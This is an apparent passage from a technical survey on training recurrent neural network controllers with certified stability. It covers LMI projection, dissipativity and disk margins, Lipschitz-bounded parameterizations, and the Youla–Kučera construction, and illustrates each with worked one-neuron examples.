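Nᵀ diag(P, Λ) N ⪯ diag(ρ²P, Λ).

For fixed P and Λ, this again limits how much a matrix can lengthen a vector, so it defines a convex set of matrices N. In the one-neuron loop, the new form is x⁺ = (0.5 + c/2)x + (c/2)z, and the worst z gives the condition |0.5 + c/2| + |c/2| ≤ ρ. At ρ = 0.95, the condition holds for c from −1.45 to 0.45.

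Keeping the certificate fixed can rule out weights that another certificate would accept. In the one-neuron loop, the last section certified c = −0.4 with the multiplier λ = 0.2. If λ stays at 0.2, the test passes only for c between −0.62 and 0.40, so the projection moves 0.6 to 0.40 instead of 0.45. A λ of about 0.45 also certifies c = 0.40, and it raises the upper end of the interval to 0.4496. The practical methods therefore alternate between moving the weights under a fixed certificate and updating the certificate for the new weights.

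### Gradient step, projection, new certificate

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this idea in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*. Their method allows much larger steps than earlier ones, which confined each update to a small box around the previous weights because their stability conditions were not convex.

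The controllers are recurrent networks, which carry memory from one time step to the next. They need this memory because the sensors measure only part of the plant's state, such as a pendulum's angle but not its speed. The learning algorithm can treat the reward as a black box, but the projection requires the matrices of the plant's linear part and an IQC for everything else.

Gu and colleagues let P and Λ change during a projection by working with the inverses Q₁ = P⁻¹ and Q₂ = Λ⁻¹. In these variables, a standard rearrangement makes the whole condition linear except for the terms Q₁⁻¹ and Q₂⁻¹, which they replace with tangents at the previous solution. For a single number, this means replacing 1/q with 2p̄ − p̄²q, where p̄ is the previous value of 1/q. The curve 1/q bends upward, so the tangent touches it at the old value and lies below it elsewhere. The resulting LMI is stricter than the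 original condition, so any solution is a valid certificate.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The learning algorithm moves the weights θ a short way along the estimated gradient of the reward, which gives θ′.
2. An SDP finds weights, Q₁ and Q₂ that satisfy the LMI. It minimizes the squared distance of the weights from θ′ plus the squared distance of Q₁ and Q₂ from their previous values.
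3. The algorithm inverts Q₁ and Q₂ to get the new P and Λ, and draws the next tangents there.

If the first projection is feasible, certifiable weights remain available throughout training, because each round's solution is also feasible for the next. That solution satisfies the current LMI, which is stricter than the exact condition, so it satisfies the exact condition too. The next round's tangents touch the curve at that solution, where the new LMI and the exact condition agree, so it also satisfies the new LMI. To start, Gu and colleagues set Λ to the identity and take P from a classical design method for linear controllers.

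This argument does not prove that the reward will improve. A projection can undo most of a gradient step, as it does when c is already at 0.45.

The experiments cover six simulated tasks, with three random seeds each: a linear and a nonlinear pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-link arm with one motor, vehicle steering, and frequency control in a 39-node model of the New England power grid. All the models are linear except the nonlinear pendulum. With plain policy gradient and the same kind of network, trajectories from some starting states diverged in every task except steering, where the vehicle is stable without control. The projected controllers converged in all six tasks and reached high reward after the first few projections.

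On the cart, the vehicle and the power grid, the projected method reached its best reward after one step. This suggests that most of its performance on these tasks came from the first projection, helped by the classical design used to get the starting P. The comparison also omits a linear controller with the same guarantee, so it can't show what the neurons contributed.

The strength of the guarantee varies between tasks. The theorem bounds the state by √cond(P)·ρᵏ‖x₀‖ after k steps, where cond(P) is the ratio of P's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Gu and colleagues use ρ = 0.98 for the cart, the arm and the vehicle, but ρ = 1 for both pendulums. At ρ = 1 the theorem limits the state to a constant multiple of its initial size but doesn't guarantee that it converges to zero. The bound on the nonlinear pendulum's gravity term holds only up to 1.4 radians, so the proof covers only motions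 that stay within that range.

### A change of variables

Tangents still exclude some controllers that the exact test would accept. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this for linear plants by replacing the products of unknowns with new variables.

The simplest case is a linear controller u = Kx that receives the whole state. With Q = P⁻¹, the condition contains the product (A + BK)Q. Defining Y = KQ turns this product into AQ + BY, which is linear in Q and Y. The solver searches over Q and Y, and K = YQ⁻¹ then gives the weights. Controllers with memory and neurons produce more products, but a larger substitution, adapted from a 1997 method for linear controllers, handles them too.

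The substitution changes which points lie between two controllers. In the earlier example, P = diag(1, 5) certifies the first loop and diag(5, 1) certifies the second. The midpoint in the new variables is (x, y)⁺ = (y/3, x/3), which is stable, whereas the midpoint in the original weights was not.

For linear plants, a controller passes the old test exactly when some corresponding choice of variables satisfies the new condition. The new condition is therefore "lossless" only relative to the old test. That test replaces each neuron with its sector, so some stable controllers still fail it.

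The controllers are also more general than those of Gu and colleagues because they can contain equilibrium layers. If every activation passes through the origin and keeps its slope within the sector, one block of the LMI makes the layer's equation a contraction, so no separate test for a unique solution is needed.

For nonlinear plants, the multiplier for the plant's own nonlinearity is still multiplied by other unknowns. Junnarkar and colleagues hold this multiplier fixed while they project the controller, then hold the controller fixed while they search for a better-centred multiplier. On a nonlinear pendulum, their four-neuron controller achieved slightly higher reward than an eight-neuron controller trained by the 2021 method.

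They also certify a controller against a learned model of the plant. A small implicit network learned the pendulum's motion with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷. The projection used this learned model, while the trial runs used the true equations. The true pendulum converged from all 49 starting states on a grid. The proof applies only to the learned model, though, because a small average error doesn't bound the error at every state. The reward also favoured stability, so the result is less informative about the certificate.

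### Projecting only when the check fails

A projection under an old certificate can move weights that need no correction. In the one-neuron loop, c = −1 is certifiable at ρ = 0.95, but with λ held at 0.2 a projection would drag it to −0.62. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, therefore check first:

1. With the new weights θ′ held fixed, an SDP looks for any P and Λ that certify them. If it succeeds, the weights stay as they are.
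2. If it fails, the algorithm translates θ′ into the new variables, using the last P and Λ, and projects there.
3. It keeps only the certificate from that projection and discards the weights.
4. It returns to θ′ and finds the nearest original weights that this certificate accepts.

The last step matters because two controllers can be close in the new variables but far apart in their weights. Training directly in the new variables, as in the 2022 method, gave results that varied more between seeds and sometimes dropped suddenly. Converting back can also involve inverting a nearly singular matrix. To avoid that, the algorithm accepts a projection slightly farther away than the nearest one, by 10 per cent for example, so that it can choose a better-conditioned matrix.

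The paper also extends the guarantee from stability to dissipativity. Let d be a disturbance and e the output that the engineer cares about. A closed loop is dissipative if some function S ≥ 0 of the state satisfies

S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d(t), e(t)) dt

for every T and every trajectory. S works like stored energy, and the chosen function s limits how fast it can enter. With s = 0 and S positive away from the target, S can never rise, which gives stability. With s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖² and a start at rest, the total energy of e is at most γ² times that of d. This is an L₂ gain bound of γ, which limits how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances. The method needs the quadratic part of s in e to be zero or negative, as it is in both cases.

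### What the neurons add to a linear controller

In the pendulum experiment, the reward conflicts with stability. It penalizes only squared torque, so the behaviour with the lowest penalty is to do nothing and let the pendulum fall. The two unconstrained networks learned to do this. The dissipative network, which has 16 neurons, and a linear controller were both trained under a constraint that required them to keep the loop stable. Both started from the same kind of linear design. By the end of training, the network's penalty was a tenth of the linear controller's.

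Starting states lay up to 108 degrees from upright. The network took longer to bring the pendulum up, which the reward did not discourage. Since each trial lasted only two seconds, some of the saving may come from postponing effort until after the trial ended. The experiment used three seeds. The controllers run in continuous time while the simulation advances in small steps, so the proof does not strictly cover the simulated loop.

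Because the test uses the global sector, the certified controller's linear part must stabilize the plant by itself. Learning can therefore modify a working linear controller, but cannot replace it with a controller that depends on its neurons for stability.

Further runs show how sensitive training is to two settings. Each cost is a fraction of the largest possible cost, averaged over three seeds.

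| Setting | Value | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 32 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Learning steps per projection | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The rows for 16 neurons and for projection at every step use the same standard settings, but their costs are 0.05 and 0.02. A third comparison, which varies a numerical conditioning parameter, gives 0.03 for those settings. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore noise, but the increases with 32 neurons and when projecting only every 20 steps are much larger. A bigger network can represent every controller a smaller one can, so its poor result reflects unstable training rather than a lack of good controllers. When projections are rare, the weights probably drift further and each correction undoes more of the learning. The controllers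 tried between projections also have no guarantee, which rules out infrequent projection on hardware.

The comparison with a linear controller depends on how well the algorithm trained each one. Calafiore and El Ghaoui avoid this dependence for the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1 by proving that a clipped two-neuron network beats every linear controller. Starting states lie between −1 and 1, and a linear controller must respect the input limit at x₀ = 1, so its first input can be at most |x₀| in size from any start. The next state is therefore at least 0.5|x₀| in size, and the sum of x² is at least 1.25x₀² whatever happens afterwards. This also holds for linear controllers with memory, because the memory is still empty at the first step. The average of x₀² is 1/3, so every linear controller has an expected cost of at least 0.417.

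The network achieves 0.361, which is below that bound, because it brings the state to zero in one step from any start within 2/3 and in two steps from the others. The example proves that an advantage exists, but it has only one state variable, so it gives little indication of how large the advantage would be on larger plants.

### Margins for an imperfect model

A weight at the edge of the certified set leaves little room for error in the model. At c = 0.45, the one-neuron loop becomes unstable if the actuator is about 11 per cent stronger than assumed. Engineers traditionally guard against such errors with a gain margin, which is how far the loop's strength can be off before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin, which is the equivalent for delay, measured as an angle. US aviation rules use these margins. But each margin covers one kind of error on its own, so a loop with large gain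 and phase margins can still fail when small errors in strength and delay occur together.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train networks with a guaranteed disk margin, which allows both errors at once. In its symmetric form, the disk margin requires the loop to stay stable when the plant's input is multiplied by any factor

(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with δ a complex number and |δ| < α.

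A complex factor changes both the size and the timing of a signal. For α = 0.353, the method allows real factors from 0.70 to 1.43, a margin of 3 decibels, and delays of up to 20 degrees. In the one-neuron loop, the real factors alone would limit c to between about −1.05 and 0.35. To cover neural controllers, the method replaces δ with any unknown component whose L₂ gain is below α. An IQC describes that component, and the check-first algorithm works as before, except that the component's multiplier changes only during the check.

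The test plant is a cart carrying a flexible rod. Over three runs, the network with guaranteed margins earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. A linear controller with the same margins earned about 1,500, and unconstrained networks earned about 3,000. In this test, the network with guaranteed margins closed about half the gap between the linear controller and the unconstrained networks.

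The margin was certified for a rigid rod, although training used the flexible one, and the paper does not show that the difference between them lies within the disk. The dissipativity paper accounts for this difference for the same rod. It adds an uncertain component to the rigid model, large enough that the resulting bounds contain the flexible rod's frequency response, so the certificate also applies to the flexible rod.

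### Other ways to keep the weights within bounds

One certificate can also cover a whole class of policies before training begins. Jin and Lavaei bound how fast each output of the policy can change with each of its inputs, and use an SDP to check that every policy within these bounds keeps the loop stable. For the plant in the one-neuron loop, any controller with π(0) = 0 and a slope between −1.45 and 0.45 everywhere achieves a decay factor of 0.95, however many neurons it has. Training then needs no new certificate after each step, as long as the policy stays within the bounds.

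Separate bounds for each input and output make the test less conservative. Jin and Lavaei give the example of a function with outputs tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁ and sin(x₂), where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in size. A single bound on its overall slope must be at least 1. With separate bounds, the test can take into account that the first output depends only on x₁, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second only on x₂. This helps in networks of vehicles or generators, where each local controller receives only a few measurements.

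During training, the algorithm shrinks the weight matrices whenever the bound on the network's slope exceeds a set limit. For example, if a three-layer network has a bound of 8 and the limit is 1, the algorithm halves the weights in every layer. An unstable plant first needs a conventional stabilizing controller, and learning adjusts the control inputs on top of it.

Spectral normalization is a cruder version of the same idea. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. With tanh or ReLU activations, the network then never amplifies a difference between inputs. A final scaling factor sets L, the limit on the whole network's amplification. The loop is stable if L times the plant's gain is below 1. The plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u has a gain of 2, so L must be below 0.5 to meet this condition.

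This condition does not depend on the sign of the feedback. At ρ = 0.95 it allows slopes from −0.45 to 0.45, less than half of the full certifiable range, and it excludes all the strongly corrective controllers. It cannot certify any controller for an unstable plant, because the plant's gain is infinite.

Another option is to penalize violations of the matrix condition without enforcing it. The dissipativity paper tests a soft variant of its method that adds

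λₛ · max(0, largest eigenvalue of the test matrix)

to the training loss and learns P and the multipliers together with the weights. This removes the SDPs from training. On the pendulum, the soft variant did about as well as projection early on and trained more steadily later. On the flexible rod, it earned only about a quarter of the projected network's reward and stayed close to the linear controller it had started from. Smaller values of λₛ earned more, but the final controllers failed the check.

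For both plants, Junnarkar and colleagues chose λₛ by training with several values and keeping the smallest one whose final controllers passed. This amounts to a loop of training, certifying and retraining, which an engineer can run with any learning algorithm by changing the reward, the network's size or a penalty after each failure. The controller that finally passes has as good a proof as a projected one, but those tried before it have no proof. The loop may also never end, because a failed test doesn't show whether the controller or the test is at fault.

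### When the weights change while the plant is running

The stability theorems in Gu et al. and Junnarkar et al. (2022) apply to a controller with fixed weights, although both papers describe the loop as stable throughout training. That guarantee is enough for the experiments in Gu et al., because each update uses 6,000 steps of data gathered with constant weights, in separate trials of at most 200 steps. On a machine that never stops, the weights would change mid-trajectory, and switching between controllers can make the loop unstable even if each one is certified.

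The certificates show how slowly the controllers must change. While one controller is in use, its Lyapunov function V shrinks by at least a factor of ρ² per step. At a switch, the new controller brings its own function, which may assign a higher value to the same state. Suppose the increase is at most a factor of μ, which means P_new ⪯ μP_old. If each controller stays in use for at least T steps, the value right after one switch is at most μρ²ᵀ times the value right after the previous switch. The loop is stable if

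μρ²ᵀ < 1.

With μ = 4 and ρ = 0.95, 13 steps give a factor of 1.05 and 14 steps give 0.95, so each controller must run for at least 14 steps.

The rule is sufficient but can require far more steps than necessary. For the two loops (2y, 0) and (0, 2x), the certificates diag(1, 5) and diag(5, 1) give μ = 5 and ρ² = 0.8, so the rule requires eight steps. Two are enough, because either loop brings every state to zero in two steps.

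None of the projection methods limits μ. The method of Gu and colleagues discourages large changes in P⁻¹, which tends to keep μ small without bounding it. The check-first algorithm accepts any P that certifies the new weights, so μ could be large even after a small learning step. An engineer could add P_new ⪯ μP_old to the SDP, since it is an LMI, and choose μ to match the time between updates, but this would exclude some controllers.

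Controllers with memory raise a further problem. In the 2022 method, the memory's coordinates can be chosen freely when converting back from the new variables. Any choice gives the same controller behavior if the memory starts empty. But if the coordinates change during a run, the stored numbers are still in the old coordinates, and V can jump.

Exploration noise is a separate problem, because the stability theorems of 2021 and 2022 assume that the plant receives exactly the network's output. The disk margin doesn't cover this noise either, since it covers errors proportional to the input, and noise remains when the input is zero. An L₂ gain bound covers noise of finite total energy, provided that the disturbance d enters at the plant's input. The flexible-rod experiment in the dissipativity paper has this form, with a certified gain below 1, but again for fixed weights. In the pendulum experiment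 s is zero, so the certificate doesn't cover noise.

Of these methods, only Jin and Lavaei's explicitly covers both changing weights and noise. It can because a single P certifies the entire class of policies, so μ equals 1 and the weights may change at any moment. In the one-neuron loop, V = x² likewise works for every c between −1.45 and 0.45, so c can change at every step and the state still shrinks by at least 5 per cent each time.

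The projection methods could offer the same protection for unstable plants if they kept one P throughout training. The multipliers in Λ could still change, because they are not part of V. With an L₂ gain condition, the energy inequality would hold across every update and also account for the noise. However, the learner could search only the convex set for that P, so the initial choice of P would limit how good a controller it could find.

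## Controllers that are stable for every setting of the weights

Projection returns the weights to the certified set if a learning step moves them outside it. Direct parameterization makes this correction unnecessary. The learning algorithm adjusts free parameters, which can take any real values, and a formula converts them into weights that always satisfy the stability condition.

For the one-neuron loop x⁺ = 0.5x + c·tanh(x), a single line is enough. With a decay factor of 0.95, the certifiable weights lie between −1.45 and 0.45, so set

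c = −0.5 + 0.95·tanh(θ)

and let gradient descent adjust θ. No θ gives a weight outside the range, and every weight strictly inside it comes from some θ. If the reward favours c = 0.6, then θ keeps growing and c creeps up towards 0.45. The slope of tanh shrinks along the way, so learning slows down near the limit.

For larger networks, most of these formulas rest on one fact. For any square matrix X and any ε > 0, the matrix XᵀX + εI has only positive eigenvalues, because

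vᵀ(XᵀX + εI)v = ‖Xv‖² + ε‖v‖² > 0 for every nonzero v.

An LMI requires the weights to make some matrix positive. A direct parameterization instead starts with a matrix that is positive for every value of the free parameter X and computes the weights from it.

### Contraction and Lipschitz bounds

The networks in this section satisfy a stability condition called contraction. A system with state ξ is contracting if there are constants K > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that any two trajectories a and b with the same input sequence satisfy

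‖ξₜᵃ − ξₜᵇ‖ ≤ K αᵗ ‖ξ₀ᵃ − ξ₀ᵇ‖.

The effect of the starting state therefore decays exponentially for any input. The definition uses no target state, so it avoids Talukder and Kumar's objection that many tests need an equilibrium known in advance.

A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change when the input changes. A network g without memory is γ-Lipschitz if ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ γ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b. For a system with memory, the norms apply to whole signals, and the right side has an extra term that depends on the two starting states. For example, ξ⁺ = 0.5ξ + s is contracting with α = 0.5, and the map from s to ξ is 2-Lipschitz.

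*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on layers with such bounds. Spectral normalization, described in the last section, bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results, which can greatly overestimate the sensitivity of the whole network. An SDP that covers all the layers together gives a tighter bound. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) gives a formula that produces exactly the networks that satisfy the SDP bound, so training requires neither solving the SDP nor using a projection.

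### From free parameters to a recurrent network

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, use these feedforward networks inside a recurrent one, the robust recurrent deep network. Leaving out biases, its state ξ evolves as

ξ⁺ = Aξ + B₁η + B₂s, z = C₁ξ + D₁₂s, η = g(z),

where s is the input and g is any 1-Lipschitz network. The output is another linear combination of ξ, η and s. Only A, B₁ and C₁ affect contraction, so the algorithm can learn the other matrices freely.

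If ξ has n entries, the free parameters are a 2n × 2n matrix X, an n × n matrix Y, the matrix C₁, and a matrix B̄ of the same size as B₁. The formula has three steps:

1. Compute H = XᵀX + εI + diag(C₁ᵀC₁, B̄B̄ᵀ) and cut it into four n × n blocks, H₁₁ and H₂₂ on the diagonal and H₂₁ at the lower left.
2. Compute E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ). This matrix always has an inverse, because vᵀEv is positive for every nonzero v.
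3. Set A = E⁻¹H₂₁ and B₁ = E⁻¹B̄.

To see why the result is contracting, take two trajectories with the same input and write Δ for the difference between them. The energy-like function V(Δξ) = ΔξᵀEᵀH₂₂⁻¹EΔξ plays the role of the Lyapunov function. Subtracting the block-diagonal term from H leaves XᵀX + εI, which is positive, and some matrix algebra turns this into

V(Δξ⁺) − V(Δξ) < ‖Δη‖² − ‖Δz‖² whenever Δξ ≠ 0.

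Since g is 1-Lipschitz, ‖Δη‖ is at most ‖Δz‖, so V falls at every step. The Lipschitz bound on g serves the same purpose as the sector bounds in the semidefinite tests.

With one state variable and one neuron, the whole argument fits on a line. If X₁ and X₂ are the columns of X, then

E = ½(‖X₁‖² + ‖X₂‖² + C₁² + B̄²) + ε, A = X₁·X₂/E, B₁ = B̄/E.

The network multiplies a difference in ξ by at most |A| + |B₁C₁|. The absolute value of a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so this factor is below 1 for any choice of parameters. For example, if X₁ = (1, 0), X₂ = (2, 1), C₁ = 1 and B̄ = 2, with ε negligible, then E = 5.5, A and B₁ are both 0.36, and the factor is 0.73. If a large gradient step moves B̄ to 200, E rises to about 20,000 and B₁ falls to 0.01, and the network is still contracting, though it may be useless.

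Requiring g to be 1-Lipschitz is less restrictive than it looks beside the semidefinite tests, which could tune a multiplier for every neuron. Multipliers rescale the signals between the linear part and g. Barbara and colleagues point out that these two parts are learned together, so the learned weights can absorb any such rescaling.

Measuring distance differently leads to a simpler formula. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, study continuous-time systems in which the distance between trajectories never grows, measured by the sum of the absolute coordinate differences or by the largest one. They prove that every such system is a decay term −cx plus a remainder with a Lipschitz bound, so replacing the remainder with a Lipschitz-bounded network parameterizes these systems directly. But these norms exclude some stable systems. With two state variables, the eigenvalues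 must lie in a cone, which rules out systems that oscillate fast relative to how quickly they settle.

### RENs and R2DNs

The R2DN modifies the recurrent equilibrium network (REN), the type of controller that Junnarkar and colleagues trained by projection. A REN applies a scalar activation such as tanh to each neuron and lets the neurons feed back into each other through a matrix D₁₁, so it contains an equilibrium layer. An R2DN gets its depth from g instead. Setting D₁₁ to zero removes the equilibrium layer, which makes the network much faster to run and train.

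If g is an ordinary layered network, the R2DN is equivalent to a larger REN whose D₁₁ is mostly zeros. However, the known formulas for RENs produce either a full D₁₁ or a full lower triangle, and there is no obvious way to impose a sparser pattern, such as that of a convolutional network. An R2DN can use any 1-Lipschitz architecture as g, including transformer-like ones that no equilibrium layer can represent. When an R2DN needs an overall Lipschitz bound as well as contraction, the current formula removes the direct linear path from input to output, which may be a disadvantage when the bound is tight.

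The R2DN paper compares the two on five tasks, using models with similar numbers of parameters. The two perform about equally well at controlling a linear plant and at classifying scrambled images of digits read one pixel at a time. The R2DN is slightly worse at modelling the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft and at classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs, and better at estimating the state of a reaction-diffusion process. All the models were contracting but had no prescribed Lipschitz bound, so the comparison doesn't show how much the missing linear path hurts performance.

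### A stable controller can destabilize a stable plant

A contracting controller can still destabilize a stable plant, because contraction is a property of the network alone. For example, the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u is stable, and the controller u = 0.6x is trivially contracting because it has no memory. Together they give x⁺ = 1.1x, which is unstable.

One remedy is to limit the controller's gain, as spectral normalization does. By the small-gain theorem, this also works for controllers with memory, provided that the product of the controller's and the plant's L₂ gains is below 1. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, give a direct parameterization for controllers with a prescribed gain. Their network, the L2RU, alternates linear recurrent systems with Lipschitz-bounded networks. The eigenvalues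 of each linear part are

λ = exp(−exp(μ) + i·exp(θ)),

whose magnitude, exp(−exp(μ)), is below 1 for every real μ. The formula then scales the linear part's other matrices to keep its gain within a bound, and finally scales the output layer so that the whole network meets the prescribed limit. It cannot produce every linear system within the bound, because it relies on sufficient conditions, though it can get very close to the limit.

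The approach needs an upper bound on the plant's gain, but Zakwan and colleagues note that simulations give only lower bounds. Like spectral normalization, the condition also rules out unstable plants and strongly corrective controllers.

Zakwan and colleagues simulate four wheeled robots that reach their goals without hitting obstacles or one another. They compute a plant gain of 18.573, which limits the controller's gain to about 0.054, and report that this limit does not appreciably reduce performance. The guarantee in this example is doubtful because, in the printed model, each input shifts the robot's position permanently. A single brief input therefore produces a deviation that never dies out and has infinite total energy. Such a plant has a finite gain only if some other feedback pulls the robot back, and the printed equations contain none.

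### The Youla–Kučera construction

A better remedy is to give the network only signals that its own output cannot influence. The idea dates from the 1970s, when Youla and Kučera independently described all the linear controllers that stabilize a linear plant. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with RENs.

The designer first supplies a base controller that stabilizes the plant and an observer, a copy of the plant model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its measurements. The learned network Q receives the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, which is zero when the prediction is perfect. The plant's input is the sum of the base controller's output and Q's output ũ.

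For a linear plant, a few lines of algebra show that the loop stays stable. A, B and C now describe the plant again, d is a disturbance and n is measurement noise:

- plant: x⁺ = Ax + Bu + d, y = Cx + n
- observer: x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)
- controller: u = −Kx̂ + ũ, with ũ = Q(y − Cx̂).

The designer chooses K and L so that A − BK and A − LC are stable. Subtracting the observer from the plant gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

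e⁺ = (A − LC)e + d − Ln.

The input u has cancelled, because it enters the plant and the observer in the same way. The prediction error y − Cx̂ = Ce + n therefore doesn't depend on anything Q does. The plant's state follows

x⁺ = (A − BK)x + BKe + Bũ + d.

So the error drives Q, and both drive the plant, but nothing feeds back into the error. A chain of stable systems is stable, so the whole system is stable for any stable Q, however large its gain.

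Suppose the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u has the base controller u = −0.6x, and x is measured exactly. The prediction for the next step is 1.1x + u, so the prediction error equals the last disturbance. At the first step, it equals the starting state. Q multiplies this error by a weight θ. From x = 1 without further disturbances, the next state is 0.5 + θ, and after that the state halves at every step. With θ = −0.5, the next state is zero. With θ = −1,000, the state jumps to −999.5 before it decays, so the loop is stable for every θ but not necessarily safe. If Q received x itself, as in ordinary residual reinforcement learning, which adds a learned correction to a base controller, the loop would be unstable for any θ above 0.5 or below −1.5.

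The construction also helps when the controller learns on a running plant. If the observer receives the input actually applied, exploration noise cancels from the error equation just as ũ does, and bounded noise causes only a bounded deviation. Changing the weights during a run cannot destabilize the base loop either, but Q must remain stable while its weights change. For a network with memory, this again requires a single V that works before and after each update.

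### What model error changes

The cancellation requires an exact model. Suppose the true plant in the example is x⁺ = 1.2x + u while the observer still uses 1.1. The prediction error is then 0.1 times the previous state, and the closed loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.6xₜ + 0.1θxₜ₋₁.

The network's output now feeds back into its input, and the loop is stable only for θ between −10 and 4. If the coefficient is 1.11 instead of 1.2, the loop is stable for θ between −100 and 49.

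A gain limit on Q restores the guarantee. In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate prove that the loop is stable if

gain of Q < 1 / (gain of the model error × (gain of the plant + 1)),

where the plant includes its base controller. In the example, this allows |θ| up to about 2.9 for the larger error and 33 for the smaller one. The limit is cautious, but it goes to infinity as the model improves, whereas the ordinary small-gain condition would hold |θ| below 0.5 even with a perfect model. Gain-bounded networks such as the L2RU fit this purpose well. The designer still needs an upper bound on the model error, which is hard to obtain for a nonlinear plant.

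### Which controllers the construction can represent

With a perfect model, the construction includes every stabilizing controller for many kinds of plant. Furieri and colleagues prove this from the fact that, under any stabilizing controller, some stable map takes the disturbances to the inputs. The disturbances can be recovered from the prediction errors, so a Q equal to this map produces exactly the same inputs.

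For example, the controller u = −x gives x⁺ = 0.1x + d in the plant above. To reproduce it with the base controller u = −0.6x, Q has to output −0.4x, and it can compute x from the prediction errors s through ξ⁺ = 0.1ξ + s. This Q is stable but needs memory, which is why the learned part is a recurrent network. No stable Q can reproduce u = 0, which leaves the plant unstable, because Q would have to run the unstable recursion ξ⁺ = 1.1ξ + s.

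The construction's coverage depends on the plant and the definition of stability. In the table, a loop is finite-gain stable if the energy of its signals is at most a constant times the energy of the disturbances, plus a term that depends on the starting state.

| Construction | What the designer supplies | Closed loops it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Youla, linear plant | Model, base controller, observer | All contracting and Lipschitz loops, and no others |
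| Youla, nonlinear plant, whole state measured | Model, base controller | The same |
| Youla, nonlinear plant, state partly measured | Model, base controller, contracting observer | All finite-gain stable loops, if the base controller is itself finite-gain stable |
| Small-gain controller | Upper bound on the gain of a stable plant | Only loops whose controller stays below the gain limit |

In the third row, a contracting Q doesn't guarantee a contracting loop. Barbara and colleagues give the counterexample x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + d, with an exact copy as the observer and Q(s) = min(2.5 − 5s, 0). The absolute value keeps u from cancelling out of the prediction error, so the error depends on what Q does. Under a constant disturbance of 2, trajectories from two different starting points never merge. They stay within a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance, which Barbara and colleagues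 prove holds in general, and they merge if the disturbance disappears.

The table assumes that Q can be any stable system, but a real network has a finite size. Large enough RENs can approximate every contracting and Lipschitz system. Furieri and colleagues didn't know of a similar result for the wider class of finite-gain systems.

To get this generality, a designer must first solve a simpler version of the control problem. For a nonlinear plant with few sensors, designing a contracting observer may be the hardest part. The same kind of network can help with this. *Neural Networks in the Loop* (Manchester, Wang and Barbara, 2026), a survey of networks with built-in guarantees, includes observers with guaranteed convergence among their uses. The projection method of Junnarkar and colleagues needs no separate base controller, but it does need a model, and its sector bounds exclude some stabilizing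 controllers.

### Experiments with Youla-REN

Barbara and colleagues test the combination, which they call Youla-REN, on three simulated plants. The first has three state variables, two of them measured, and a cost that penalizes only the size of the input. Applying no input would minimize this cost but leave the plant unstable. Across ten random seeds, Youla-REN still kept the loop stable while reducing the cost well below the base controller's.

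The second plant is a classic linear example whose optimal controller is barely stable, so good policies lie close to unstable ones. Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. The comparison policy, which used the same base controller and type of network but fed the network raw measurements, never came near the optimum. Some trained versions of it beat the base controller over the length of a training run but diverged in longer tests, so the training cost alone would not have revealed the instability.

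The third is a linearized cart with a pole whose mass may be between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The observer assumes 0.2, so the model is usually wrong, and Q needs a gain limit. Barbara and colleagues let this limit vary with frequency by placing fixed filters around the network. Over the whole range of masses, the resulting controller performed nearly as well as a linear one designed with knowledge of the true mass. A residual policy with an LSTM, a common recurrent network without stability guarantees, worked for most masses but was unstable for the lightest poles.

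Removing one component at a time shows how much each contributes to performance. With a linear Q, the cost levelled off at a much higher value, so the neurons contribute here, perhaps by adapting to the mass. Removing the filter also raised the cost. Performance fell most when the network received measurements instead of prediction errors while the stability guarantee was kept. The network's output affects the measurements far more than it affects the prediction errors, so the small-gain condition sets a much lower limit on the network's gain.

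Policies that learned without a base controller or observer often failed to stabilize the cart. The best LSTMs reached a similar cost only after much longer training, and they too became unstable in longer tests. Because these policies lacked the prior knowledge as well as the guarantee, the comparison measures the value of both. The residual policies are a fairer comparison because they had the base controller, but they lacked the observer.

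### Performance boosting

Furieri and colleagues had applied the same principle, under the name performance boosting, a year earlier to plants whose whole state is measured. In their simulations, two vehicles with nonlinear drag had to pass between obstacles. A simple base controller brought each vehicle to its target but let them collide. A small REN, trained from 100 starting positions, learned to avoid collisions. When Furieri and colleagues stopped training after 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the planned epochs, the vehicles took worse paths but still reached their targets.

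The trained controller also worked when the vehicles were 10 per cent lighter or heavier than the model assumed. Furieri and colleagues did not prove that it would, because they did not compute the bound on the model error that their theorem requires.

The method also extends to networks of plants. Each local controller can compute its own prediction error from its neighbours' states, so a power grid, for example, would not need a central controller.

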